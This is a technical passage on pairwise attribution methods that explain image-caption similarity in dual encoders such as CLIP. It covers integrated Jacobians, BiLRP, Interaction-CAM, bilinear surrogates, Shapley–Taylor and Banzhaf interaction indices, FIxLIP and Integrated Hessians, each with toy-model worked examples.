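This much holds for any smooth function of two inputs. The next step needs a dual encoder. Since s is the sum of g_k(x)h_k(y) over the coordinates k of the embeddings, its mixed derivative is a sum of products:

$$\frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}=\sum_k\frac{\partial g_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial h_k(y)}{\partial y_j}$$

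The first factor doesn't depend on the text and the second doesn't depend on the image, so the double integral separates into a product of two single integrals. If both paths are straight lines, as in integrated gradients, each single integral is an input difference times an average derivative:

$$J^g_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The table of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs is the Jacobian, which gives the method its name. With J^h defined in the same way for the text encoder, the attribution of the pair (i, j) is

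$$A_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)\Big(\sum_k J^g_{ki}\,J^h_{kj}\Big)(y_j-y'_j),\qquad \sum_{i,j}A_{ij}=\Delta$$

The separation also reduces computation. With 50 steps per path, the method needs 50 Jacobians from each encoder, whereas a double integral on the same grid would need 2,500 evaluations. The separation would not hold for a model whose text layers attend to the image.

Strictly, i and j index single numbers, and each patch or token has hundreds of them. With 196 patches, 12 tokens and 512 numbers for each, A would have more than 600 million entries. Because the entries are additive, Moeller and colleagues sum them within each pair of patch and token, which leaves 2,352. They can then add up the columns for selected words to get a heatmap for those words.

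Let **u**ᵢ be the vector of patch i's integrated gradients, one for each coordinate of the image embedding, and let **w**ⱼ be the corresponding vector for word j and the text embedding. Then A_ij is **u**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ, as in the linear case. It is positive if the patch and the word move their embeddings in broadly the same direction. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, which applies the method to CLIP, interprets the entries as showing which parts of the two inputs match and which don't. That interpretation is fair, but both movements are measured from a baseline, so a different baseline can change an entry's sign.

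Some of the classical axioms still hold when x and y are the actual inputs. A patch that never changes the image embedding gets a row of zeros in the matrix. The double integral contains only the score, so two models that compute the same scores get the same matrix. Stretching a coordinate of the image embeddings and shrinking the matching text coordinate therefore has no effect, although it changed the label-free attributions.

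### The missing three points

In the toy model, the derivatives are constant. The dog patch moves the image embedding by (2, 0) and the ball patch moves it by (0, 2). The word "dog" moves the text embedding by (1, 0) and "ball" moves it by (0, 1). The matrix is

| | "dog" | "ball" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 2 | 0 |
| Ball patch | 0 | 2 |

The second toy model matches each patch to the wrong word, so the 2s and 0s in its matrix are swapped. The matrix therefore distinguishes two models that no pair of single-feature heatmaps could distinguish.

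The entries sum to 4, but the score is 7. The four-term difference, 7 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 4, accounts for the gap. One of the three missing points is the caption's score against the blank image, which comes entirely from the word "dog". The other two are the image's score with no caption, which comes entirely from the ball patch.

Moeller and colleagues state that the matrix sums approximately to the score if the three scores that involve a baseline are close to zero. Any error from these baseline scores is separate from the numerical error of the integral, and taking more steps reduces only the numerical error.

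Under the cosine, the approximation can even have the wrong sign. In the toy model, the cosine is 0.868 for the full pair, 0.447 for the blank image with the caption, 0.555 for the image with no caption and 0 for both baselines, so the matrix would sum to −0.13. The toy model's constants are large compared with its features, so this example shows what can happen but doesn't estimate the error in CLIP. Checking a real pair takes little compute, because the three extra scores require only the embeddings of the black image and the padding.

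For sentences, Möller and colleagues removed the gap by changing the model. They subtract the baseline's embedding from every embedding, which maps the baseline to zero, and replace the cosine with a dot product because a zero vector has no direction. In the toy model, the shifted embeddings are (2, 2) and (1, 1), and their dot product is 4. In general, the shifted dot product is exactly Δ, so the changed model outputs the quantity that the matrix divides.

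The shifted model differs from the original, however, and needs fine-tuning. The best shifted model reached a rank correlation of 85.9 (out of 100) with human similarity ratings, against 87.6 for its unmodified counterpart. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, describes the version for unmodified models as an approximation that correlates sufficiently with the exact one. A correlation between two sets of attributions doesn't restore completeness, because a missing constant doesn't change the correlation.

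There is also a way to get an exact sum without changing the model. By completeness, the embeddings are g(x) = g(x′) + Σ**u**ᵢ and h(y) = h(y′) + Σ**w**ⱼ. Multiplying these out gives

$$s(x,y)=g(x')\cdot h(y')+\sum_i\mathbf u_i\cdot h(y')+\sum_j g(x')\cdot\mathbf w_j+\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}$$

In the toy model this is 0 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 7. The extra terms reuse vectors that the method has already computed. They also partly address an objection from Baniecki and colleagues, who point out that integrated Jacobians cover only cross-modal effects. A joint effect of two patches that involves no words is now included in the sum, but it is split between the two patches.

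By the identity, summing patch i's entries over all words gives **u**ᵢ · (h(y) − h(y′)). This is the patch's integrated gradient for the score with the caption minus the score with padding. The projected heatmap is therefore a contrast, like those of Lin and colleagues, with padding as the foil. In the toy model, it gives both patches 2, while the ordinary heatmap for the same caption gives them 2 and 4.

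Möller and colleagues call their attributions "provably correct" because they add up to the prediction. Even when the sum is exact, a matrix with the whole total in one corner and zeros elsewhere would add up to the same number. The choice of straight paths determines the individual entries.

### Dividends factor into an image part and a text part

The masking game gives a sharper account of which effects a dual encoder can produce. The derivation here is original, though it needs nothing beyond the definition of a dividend. Let g_S be the image embedding when only the patches in S are visible, and h_T the text embedding when only the words in T are visible. The game's value is then g_S · h_T. To find the dividend of a set A of patches together with a set B of words, add and subtract the values of all their subsets:

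$$m(A\cup B)=\sum_{S\subseteq A}\sum_{T\subseteq B}(-1)^{|A|-|S|+|B|-|T|}\;g_S\cdot h_T$$

The sign is a product of one factor for the patches and one for the words, and a dot product is linear in each of its vectors. The double sum therefore splits:

$$m(A\cup B)=\delta g(A)\cdot\delta h(B),\qquad \delta g(A)=\sum_{S\subseteq A}(-1)^{|A|-|S|}g_S$$

with δh defined in the same way. Each dividend is the dot product of an image dividend and a text dividend, both of which are vectors. For one patch and one word, this reads (g_i − g_∅) · (h_j − h_∅), which is the four-term difference again, with everything else hidden.

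The factorisation still holds when the model divides g_S and h_T by their lengths. The length of g_S depends only on S and the length of h_T only on T, so the same argument applies to the unit vectors. SigLIP's scale multiplies every dividend, and its bias adds only to the dividend of the empty set. The factorisation fails for softmax probabilities, because they are not dot products of an image vector and a text vector.

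Normalisation changes the dividends. Each cell of this table lists the toy model's dividend under the dot product, followed by its dividend under the cosine.

| Set of patches | no words | "dog" | "ball" | both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0.71 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −0.26 |
| dog | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| ball | 2 / 0.89 | 0 / −0.65 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0.31 |
| both | 0 / −0.34 | 0 / 0.37 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −0.16 |

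The factors determine when each kind of effect appears:

- A patch has an effect of its own if it moves the image embedding in a direction that is not perpendicular to the empty caption's embedding. Under the cosine, that embedding has length 1, so it can't vanish.
- Two patches have an intra-modal effect, one that needs no words, if the movement caused by one depends on whether the other is visible, and if the resulting image dividend is not perpendicular to the empty caption's embedding. Attention can cause such a dependence, and so can the division by length. In the toy model, the division alone produces the −0.34.
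- Two patches and a word have a joint effect if the same image dividend is not perpendicular to the word's dividend. This can happen even when both baselines have embeddings of zero.

The same rules hold with patches and words exchanged. Every term multiplies an image quantity by a text quantity, but one of these can be the embedding of a blank input, which contains no feature to interact with. The rules therefore qualify the claim by Moeller and colleagues that a dual encoder's predictions depend only on interactions between the two inputs.

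Möller and colleagues shift the embeddings, which sets δg(∅) and δh(∅) to zero and leaves all other factors unchanged. This removes the table's first row and first column. The remaining cells sum to Δ, which is 4 for the dot product and −0.13 for the cosine.

Some of those cells involve three or four features, and a matrix of pairs has no entries for them. Suppose one coordinate of the image embedding is 6x₁x₂, which is nonzero only when both patches are present, and the matching text coordinate is y₁. The only nonzero dividend is 6, for all three features together. Integrated Jacobians assign 3 to each of the two patch-word pairs. The sum is correct, but the matrix would be the same if each patch contributed 3 independently.

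### BiLRP and networks without biases

Eberle and colleagues developed an earlier pairwise method, BiLRP, for comparing two images. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts at the output and passes credit back through the network one layer at a time. For each coordinate of the embedding, neuron j receives its credit C_j from the neurons k in the layer above:

$$C_j=\sum_k\frac{c_{jk}}{\sum_i c_{ik}}\,C_k,\qquad c_{jk}=a_j\big(w_{jk}+\gamma\max(w_{jk},0)\big)$$

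Here a_j is the neuron's activation, w_jk is the weight of its connection to k, and γ is a setting that gives positive weights a larger share. BiLRP runs this once per coordinate for each image, multiplies the credits of the two images and adds up the products. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) writes the result as a sum of outer products:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x')=\sum_m \mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m,x)\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m,x')$$

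In this formula, φ_m is coordinate m of the embedding and x′ is the second image, not a baseline. The formula has the same structure as integrated Jacobians, with LRP in place of integrated gradients. The number of backward passes grows with the number of coordinates, so Eberle and colleagues add a layer that projects the embedding to fewer dimensions.

BiLRP is provably conservative, meaning that the scores of the pairs sum to the similarity score, for networks of linear layers and ReLUs with all biases at zero. The fractions in the propagation rule sum to 1 over j, so the total credit stays the same from layer to layer. At the input, the credits for coordinate m sum to φ_m(x) for one image and φ_m(x′) for the other. Multiplying these two sums and adding the products over m gives the dot product, which is the similarity score.

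A neuron that outputs x + 1 shows why biases matter. When x = 2, it outputs 3, and the input accounts for 2 of that. A rule that assigns the remaining 1 to the bias passes only 2 back to the input, so the input's attribution is less than the output. Assigning all 3 to the input avoids this shortfall but credits the input with 1 that the neuron would output even if x were 0.

This condition is closely related to the one for integrated Jacobians. A ReLU network without biases is positively homogeneous, so doubling the input doubles the embedding, and an input of zeros gives an embedding of zero. If the baselines are zeros, all three baseline scores are zero and Δ equals the score. Removing the two constants from the toy model lowers its score from 7 to 4, and the matrix then accounts for the whole score.

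For such networks, the two methods can also agree entry by entry. Eberle and colleagues show that at γ = 0, BiLRP reduces to multiplying the features by the score's mixed second derivatives. They also show that a homogeneous network has the same gradient at every point on the line from zero to the input. Averaging over that line therefore leaves the gradient unchanged, so integrated Jacobians give the same matrix.

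Eberle and colleagues found that a nonzero γ gave better explanations on a network trained to copy a hand-coded similarity function. They argued that the network and the function should have the same explanation because both compute the same thing. BiLRP itself violates this principle, called implementation invariance, when γ is not zero. For example, if a network computes 2x₁ − x₂ in one step, then at the input (2, 1) with γ = 1, the rule gives x₁ a score of 3.43 and x₂ a score of −0.43. If the network first computes x₁ and x₁ − x₂ and then adds them, the scores are 3.33 and −0.33. Both pairs sum to 3, as conservation requires.

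The proposition doesn't cover CLIP's Transformers, which have biases, position vectors, softmax attention and layer normalisation. Displayed scores can also fail to add up to the total. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* sums pixel pairs into patch pairs, which preserves the total, but then omits entries close to zero, so the remaining scores no longer add up to it.

### Grad-CAM for pairs

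Fawaz Sammani and colleagues, and independently Samuel Lerman and colleagues, proposed a pairwise version of Grad-CAM. Moeller and colleagues show that Sammani's version, Interaction-CAM, is a special case of integrated Jacobians with a single step and baselines of zero:

$$x_i\Big(\sum_k\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial y_j}\Big)y_j$$

The single step lies at the end of each path, so the formula uses the derivatives at the actual inputs. The result is exact for the homogeneous networks just described and for the toy model, where the derivatives are constant. In the example with 6x₁x₂, the derivative for each patch is 6, so Interaction-CAM assigns 6 to each pair. The total is 12 instead of 6, the same double counting as in leave-one-out. With 50 steps at the positions that Moeller and colleagues use, each pair gets 3.06. Using the midpoint of each step would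 give exactly 3 here.

Cosine similarity causes the same problem here as it did for gradient times input. Applying Interaction-CAM to the final embeddings, with the division by length included, gives a matrix whose entries sum to zero for every image and caption.

Moeller and colleagues derive this special case without averaging gradients over locations, a Grad-CAM step they consider unnecessary. An implementation that keeps the averaging also violates the dummy axiom in the way Hamilton and colleagues found.

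### Fitting a bilinear surrogate

InteractionLIME, by Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023), in *Model-agnostic visual explanations via approximate bilinear models*, doesn't use gradients. It masks the image and the caption at random, records the scores and fits a simple formula to them:

$$\varphi(z^a,z^b)=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,z^a_i\,z^b_j+c$$

Each z is 1 if its patch or word is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The weights W are the attributions. They explain the fitted formula, called a surrogate, and explain CLIP only to the extent that the surrogate reproduces CLIP's scores.

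The surrogate has a constant but no terms for single patches or single words, so their effects have to appear elsewhere in the fit. The right-hand column shows where they appear in the toy model, using a least-squares fit to all sixteen equally weighted entries of the masking game.

| Pair | Integrated Jacobians | Bilinear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Dog patch, "dog" | 2 | 2.27 |
| Dog patch, "ball" | 0 | −0.40 |
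| Ball patch, "dog" | 0 | 1.60 |
| Ball patch, "ball" | 2 | 2.93 |
| Sum | 4 | 6.40 |

With its constant of 0.90, the surrogate predicts 7.3 for the full pair, close to the true 7. But it assigns 1.60 to the ball patch and the word "dog" together, although they have no joint effect in the model. This value comes from their individual effects, which are 2 points for the patch and 1 for the word. A surrogate with terms for single features would fit this game perfectly.

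Moeller and colleagues reimplemented InteractionLIME because its code was not available. They drew 1,000 samples, hiding each patch and token with probability 0.3. They replaced hidden patches with the image's mean and hidden tokens with padding, and gave more weight to masked inputs whose embeddings stayed close to the originals. By their count, there are about 10 caption tokens and 200 patches, so the matrix W has about 2,000 entries, twice the number of samples. Many different matrices could fit the sampled scores equally well, and which one results depends on the training settings. This fits their report that the method was sensitive to those settings and did worse on images than on captions.

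### What changes at a late hidden layer

In their experiments, Moeller and colleagues compute the matrix with 50 steps, starting the paths at the second-last hidden representation of each encoder rather than at the pixels. Each path runs from the hidden states of the baseline to those of the actual input, so the endpoints produce the same four scores as before and the matrix still sums to Δ. This is an advantage over the method of Zhu and colleagues, whose path starts from hidden states of zero that may not correspond to any image.

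As in Zhu and colleagues' method, the guarantee does not extend to the original patches and words. In the earlier example of a network that stores the dog's content at the lawn's position, the matrix gives the 2 points to the pair of the lawn and the word "dog". Selecting the column for "dog" can also miss the part of that word's effect that has moved to later tokens. Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states are not strictly tied to the input at their position and advise against treating the attributions as guaranteed to be faithful.

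The choice of layer affects the attributions in the sentence encoders that Möller and colleagues studied. In their best model, 38% of the token pairs had negative attributions at layer 11, while 95% had positive attributions at the output representation. In one example, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence. Attributions at the hidden layers showed that the word lowered the predicted similarity, but attributions at the output didn't.

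Starting at the inputs restores the connection but can take many more steps. In the same model, the average error of the sum at layer 9 fell to 0.005 after 50 steps. At layer 7, it took 1,000 steps to reach 0.002, and for earlier layers the error had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps. A model of the same depth based on RoBERTa, another language model, did better, with an error of 0.01 at the inputs after 2,500 steps.

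## Dividing interactions fairly: Shapley and Banzhaf indices

Integrated Jacobians have no entries for effects within the image or within the caption. The dividends of the masking game cover every effect, but there are far too many to report. An interaction index condenses them into numbers for single features and small groups, usually pairs. Indices differ mainly in how they treat dividends that belong to three or more features.

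### Splitting dividends among pairs

Hamilton and colleagues used this approach to explain why a search engine considers two images similar. Their second-order game masks both inputs, just as the masking game for an image and a caption does. The Shapley value splits each dividend evenly among the features in its set, whereas their rule splits it evenly among the pairs in its set. With m(T) for the dividend of the set T, the pair of features i and j receives

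$$\phi_{ij}(v)=\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}\frac{m(T)}{\binom{|T|}{2}}$$

and single features keep their own dividends. This is the Shapley–Taylor index of order two, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) introduced in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. In the toy model it gives 2 to the ball patch, 1 to the word "dog", and 2 to each of the two matching pairs. These add up to the full score of 7, so the three points that integrated Jacobians leave out now belong to single features.

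The methods differ in how they divide a joint effect of three features. For the score 6x₁x₂y₁, which involves two patches and one word, integrated Jacobians assign 3 to each of the two patch-word pairs. The Shapley–Taylor index assigns 2 to each of three pairs, because it also counts the pair of patches. Hamilton and colleagues point out that one can share dividends among only the groups of interest. Sharing among patch-word pairs alone would again give 3 to each, but a dividend that belongs to two patches and no word could then not be assigned to any pair.

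To define the index, Dhamdhere and colleagues put all features in random order, make visible only those that come before both i and j, and measure the joint effect of i and j with the four-term difference. The index is the average of this effect over all orders. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* notes that any other weighting of the orders also keeps completeness. For example, if patches always come before words, 6x₁x₂y₁ again gives 3 to each patch-word pair, but this weighting no longer treats patches and words symmetrically.

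### The axioms, and why four are not enough

Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the Shapley–Taylor index is the only index that satisfies five axioms. Linearity and symmetry carry over from single features. Completeness now requires all numbers for single features and pairs to sum to v(N) − v(∅), the score of the full input minus that of the empty one. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that adds the same amount whatever else is visible receives that amount, and all its pairs receive zero. The fifth axiom, *interaction distribution*, is new. If the score is nonzero only when every feature in a set T is present, and T has at least two members, no single feature receives anything.

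The proof follows the one for the Shapley value. It starts with a unanimity game, which is worth 1 only when all members of a set T are present. If T has one member, the dummy axiom gives that feature 1. If T is larger, interaction distribution gives zero to its members individually, and the dummy axiom gives zero to every feature outside T and every pair that includes such a feature. The pairs inside T are interchangeable, so they share the value equally, and by completeness each receives 1 divided by the number of pairs. Linearity extends the result to all games.

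Without the fifth axiom, the index is no longer unique. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) lists two indices that satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry and completeness: the Shapley–Taylor index and the faithful Shapley index. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) proposed the faithful Shapley index in *Faith-Shap*. The Shapley value is the best additive approximation of a game under certain weights, and their index extends this to pairs by fitting a formula with single and pairwise terms that must be exact for the empty and full inputs. They prove that it is the only index of this least-squares type that satisfies the four axioms.

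The Shapley interaction index, an older rule, does not satisfy completeness because it gives single features their ordinary Shapley values, which already sum to the total. It defines the interaction of features i and j as the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent.

These rules give different results for a game that is worth 1 only when all three of its features are present. The table also includes the least-squares rule FIxLIP, with p = 0.5. The last four columns give each rule's prediction when zero, one, two or three features are visible. Each prediction is the constant plus the numbers for all visible features and pairs. The true values are 0, 0, 0 and 1.

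| Rule | Each feature | Each pair | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 7/6 | 5/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faithful Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | −1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 |

Tsai and colleagues object that interaction distribution favours pairs far too much and is less natural than Shapley's axioms. Dhamdhere and colleagues concede part of this objection, acknowledging that the numbers for pairs include larger joint effects as well as pairwise ones. In the table, each pair gets 1/3 although no pair has any effect without the third feature.

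A more practical objection for CLIP is that the Shapley–Taylor index scores single patches using inputs very unlike the model's training data. A patch's score is the cosine for an image with only that patch visible and no caption, minus the cosine for two empty inputs. The inputs for pairs are less extreme, but on average only about a third of the other features come before both members of a pair in a random order. With 226 features, the index measures a pair's joint effect with about 75 others visible.

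### A closed form and a sampling kernel

For the simple model described earlier, which scores two images by the dot product of their average features, Hamilton and colleagues derive the index without any sampling. Let x and y be the feature vectors of the two images, a and b those of their backgrounds, and HW the number of locations. The index for location (h, w) in the first image and (i, j) in the second is

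$$\phi_{hw,ij}=\frac{1}{(HW)^2}\,(x_{hw}-a_{hw})\cdot(y_{ij}-b_{ij})$$

The proof splits the score into a sum of products, one for each pair of locations. Each product can be treated as a separate game by linearity, and all other locations drop out by the dummy axiom. This leaves a two-feature game whose only joint effect is the four-term difference. Summed over all pairs of locations, the formula gives the four-term difference of the whole images, as integrated Jacobians do. The two matrices are identical here because the averaging is linear.

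Multiplying out the formula gives four products. Many vision networks already compute the first, x·y, to find matching points in two images. The other three account for the backgrounds.

CLIP's Vision Transformers read the image from a class token and divide by length, so the formula doesn't apply to them. For such models, Hamilton and colleagues fit a formula with single and pairwise terms to the scores of random masks. A mask that leaves the set S visible gets the weight

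$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\binom{|S|}{2}(n-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite when S contains no features, one feature or all of them, because the denominator is then zero. The implementation gives these masks a weight of 10⁸ instead, which makes their fit almost exact. Fitting the masks with one visible feature exactly fixes the numbers for single features, and fitting the empty and full inputs exactly ensures completeness. In the three-feature game, this leaves three pairs whose values must sum to 1, and the best fit to the remaining masks, each with two visible features, gives each pair 1/3.

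The earlier estimator handled each pair separately, but the new one uses the same set of masks for all pairs. On small random networks with 15 inputs, Hamilton and colleagues often needed about a tenth as many evaluations to reach the same accuracy.

### FIxLIP: the best fit to masked scores

FIxLIP (faithful interaction explanations of language-image pre-training models) is the method that Baniecki and colleagues designed for CLIP and SigLIP. It uses the masking game for the image and the caption and assigns a constant e₀, a number eᵢ to each patch and token, and a number e_ij to each pair, including pairs within one input. These numbers are the ones that minimise

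$$\sum_{M}p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\Big(v(M)-e_0-\sum_{i\in M}e_i-\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}\Big)^2$$

The sum runs over all masks M, where M is the set of visible features. Each mask is weighted by its probability when each feature is visible independently with probability p. At p = 0.5 all masks count equally, and a higher p gives more weight to masks that hide few features. Baniecki and colleagues mostly use 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

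The pair numbers are *weighted Banzhaf interactions*, named after John Banzhaf, who studied power in weighted voting. Each e_ij is the average joint effect of i and j when every other feature is visible with probability p. At p = 0.7, about 70% of the other features are visible, compared with a third for Shapley–Taylor.

Baniecki and colleagues note that these interactions satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. They do not list completeness, which fails in the three-feature game. A short calculation, not taken from the paper, shows that the fit misses the true value by exactly (z₁ − p)(z₂ − p)(z₃ − p), where each z is 1 for a visible feature and 0 for a hidden one. At p = 0.5, the fit is off by 1/8 for every mask. The numbers for features and pairs sum to 3p(1 − p), which is at most 3/4, but completeness requires 1. Raising p to 0.7 increases the prediction for the full input to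 0.973, but also increases the prediction for the empty input to 0.343.

The shortfall is worse for larger joint effects. If a score of 1 requires ten features together, the fit at p = 0.5 predicts about 0.05 for the full input. Such errors can occur because the full input is only one of many masks in the weighted fit. With 226 features and p = 0.7, nearly all the weight is on masks with roughly 140 to 180 visible features. The full input, which is the pair the user asked about, has a weight of about 10⁻³⁵ and therefore almost no influence on the explanation.

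With the cosine, the toy model also has joint effects of three and four features, so the rules disagree there too.

| Feature or pair | Shapley–Taylor | FIxLIP, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 0 | −0.05 |
| Ball patch | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| "dog" | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| "ball" | 0 | −0.04 |
| Dog patch, ball patch | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Dog patch, "dog" | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Dog patch, "ball" | −0.03 | −0.04 |
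| Ball patch, "dog" | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Ball patch, "ball" | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| "dog", "ball" | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.05 |
| Sum (true score 0.87) | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The signs agree wherever both numbers are nonzero, and the sums are close. Both rules give the dog patch and the word "dog" a positive interaction, although the dividend of this pair is zero. The interaction comes from larger sets, mainly the two patches together with "dog".

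### A complete sum or good predictions

Which rule is better depends on what the user wants to do with the explanation. Dividing a score among pairs requires completeness, because otherwise the parts don't add up to the score. If the user wants to know what happens when parts of the image or caption are removed, the explanation needs a good fit. In the three-feature game, for example, hiding one feature lowers the score to 0, while Shapley–Taylor predicts 1/3 and FIxLIP predicts 1/8.

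FIxLIP's values for single features are easy to misread because they are coefficients that correct for the pairs, not measures of what each feature does alone. In the three-feature game, each is −1/4, although no feature ever lowers the score. The corresponding Shapley–Taylor values are zero, which is the effect of each feature alone.

For CLIP, a good fit is probably more important than completeness. A user can measure how incomplete an explanation is with one more evaluation, by comparing its prediction for the full input with the actual score. Values that depend on nearly empty inputs have no equally simple fix. Completeness also doesn't entirely rule out a good fit, since the faithful Shapley index is a best fit that is exact on the full and empty inputs. FIxLIP has a version that uses this index, though it requires more computation.

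At p = 0.5, the fit satisfies what Tsai and colleagues call generalised 2-efficiency instead of completeness. For pairs, this means that if two features are merged into one, the merged feature's interaction with any third feature is the sum of the two original interactions. This matters because tokenizers can split a word into several tokens. Suppose the score rises by 1 only when a certain patch and both tokens of a split word are visible. The patch's interactions with the two tokens are 1/2 each, and if the word were a single token, its interaction with the patch would be 1. Under Shapley–Taylor, the two interactions sum to only 2/3, because the remaining 1/3 is assigned to the interaction between the two tokens. The property fails at other values of p. For example, the two interactions sum to 1.4 at p = 0.7.

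### Back to a heatmap

FIxLIP's first-order conversion theorem turns the numbers for pairs into an ordinary heatmap. The value of feature i is

$$e_i+p\sum_{j\ne i}e_{ij}$$

In the fitted formula, making feature i visible adds eᵢ plus e_ij for every other visible feature j. Each j is visible with probability p, so the average change is eᵢ + p Σ_{j≠i} e_ij, which is by definition the weighted Banzhaf value. The theorem is about the fitted formula, but the original game has the same weighted Banzhaf values because the best additive fit to the best pairwise fit is also the best additive fit to the game.

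At p = 0.5, every feature of the three-feature game gets −1/4 + 1/2 = 1/4, for a total of 3/4 instead of 1. In the toy model with the dot product, the same p gives the dog patch 1, the ball patch 3, "dog" 2 and "ball" 1, which are the Shapley values. At p = 0.7, they get 1.4, 3.4, 2.4 and 1.4, which sum to 8.6 although the score is 7. Both members of a pair receive 70% of its interaction, so the heatmap counts 40% of it twice. Using a high p to keep the masked inputs realistic therefore produces a heatmap that can't be read as a division of the score.

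### A grid of masks

Because a dual encoder processes the two inputs separately, FIxLIP can reuse its masks. It samples image masks and text masks independently, encodes each once, and computes the cosine for every image-text combination. Baniecki and colleagues use a budget of 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) combinations, which their rule splits into about 7,100 image masks and 300 text masks for 49 patches and 10 tokens. Using fresh masks for every score would require over four million encoder passes. On one SigLIP 2 model, reusing masks made inference more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about 5 times faster.

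The scores in a grid are not independent, because all scores in a row use the same image mask. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the grid still gives an unbiased estimate of the weighted squared error of any given explanation. Let V be the variance of this squared error over single random masks. With m_I image masks and m_T text masks, the variance of the estimate is at most V(m_I + m_T)/(m_I m_T). A lower bound of V/(m_I m_T) holds at least when m_I = m_T.

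Rearranging the exact expression in their proof gives a clearer result:

$$\frac{V_I}{m_I}+\frac{V_T}{m_T}+\frac{V_{IT}}{m_I m_T}$$

Here V_I is the part of V that depends on the image mask alone, V_T the part that depends on the text mask alone, and V_IT the rest. The large number of combinations reduces only V_IT. The expression also shows that the published upper bound is too pessimistic. With 1,000 masks of each kind, the bound allows twice the variance of 1,000 independent image-text masks, which need the same number of encoder passes. Under the exact expression, the grid's variance is never higher than that of the independent masks. Both results apply to the estimated error of a fixed explanation and don't bound the error in the numbers the fit produces.

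Independent masks have another consequence, which follows from the factorised dividends. When patch i is added to the visible patches S and word j to the visible words T, their joint effect is the dot product of two movements, g_{S∪i} − g_S for the image embedding and h_{T∪j} − h_T for the text embedding, both at unit length. Because S and T are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

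$$e_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[g_{S\cup i}-g_S\big]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[h_{T\cup j}-h_T\big]$$

In the toy model, the ball patch moves the image's unit vector by (−0.36, 0.72) on average, and the word "ball" moves the text's by (−0.13, 0.09). The dot product is 0.11, as in the table. So FIxLIP's patch-word numbers have the same structure as integrated Jacobians, but with averages over random masks instead of along a straight path. One could estimate them from one vector per feature, without fitting any pairs. This doesn't work for Shapley–Taylor, because a single random order covers both patches and words, which makes the two contexts dependent.

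Baniecki and colleagues give the grid of masks as one reason to prefer Banzhaf weights, since they did not know whether Shapley weights could be split into independent distributions for image and text. Shapley weights can't be split this way. A Shapley weight depends only on the total number of visible features. If such a weight were the product of an image part and a text part, each additional visible feature would have to multiply it by the same factor, and only weights of the form used in FIxLIP have this property. One could still draw a grid of masks and reweight the scores to match the Shapley weights, but FIxLIP's guarantees for the grid don't cover this.

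A larger model with 226 features has 25,425 pairs, so FIxLIP first computes a heatmap and fits only the 2,556 pairs among the 72 features with the largest values. This filter can drop a feature that matters. For example, it removes a patch that adds 2 to the similarity score with one word and subtracts 2 with another, because the patch's first-order value is zero. The alternative is to fit only the 5,880 patch-word pairs. If the formula keeps its terms for single features, an exact fit gives these pairs the same values as fitting all pairs would, unlike the bilinear surrogate of Joukovsky and colleagues.

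### Attributing an attribution

Integrated Hessians, a method by Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee, applies integrated gradients twice. The first application gives the attribution of feature i. The second treats that attribution as a function of the input and attributes it to every feature j. This produces a table with one entry for each ordered pair of different features and a diagonal entry for each feature by itself.

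*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) shows that this table mixes up individual and joint effects. Its example is the function x₁ + x₁x₂², with a baseline of zeros. At the input (1, 3), the output is 10, of which x₁ alone contributes 1, x₂ alone contributes 0, and the two together contribute the other 9.

| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | x₂ on x₁ | x₁ on x₂ | Sum |
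|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Metagame, Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Metagame, integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Metagame, gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 28 |

Integrated Hessians assigns only 4 of the 9 joint points to the entries for pairs. The other 5 go to the single-feature entries, and x₂ receives 4 for an individual effect that doesn't exist. This happens because the second application varies both features again, including the one whose attribution is under study. The same thing happened in a small transformer trained to add and subtract integers, where Integrated Hessians gave a minus sign an effect of its own, although a minus sign has none until a number follows it.

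The leak also explains why, as Hamilton and colleagues prove, integrated Hessians are proportional but not equal to the Shapley–Taylor index for the model with averaged features. If the toy model's only term were 2x₁y₁, integrated Hessians would assign 0.5 to the patch alone, 0.5 to the word alone, and 0.5 to each of the two ordered pairs. Integrated Jacobians assign the full 2 to the pair because each input follows its own path, which prevents the leak between image and text.

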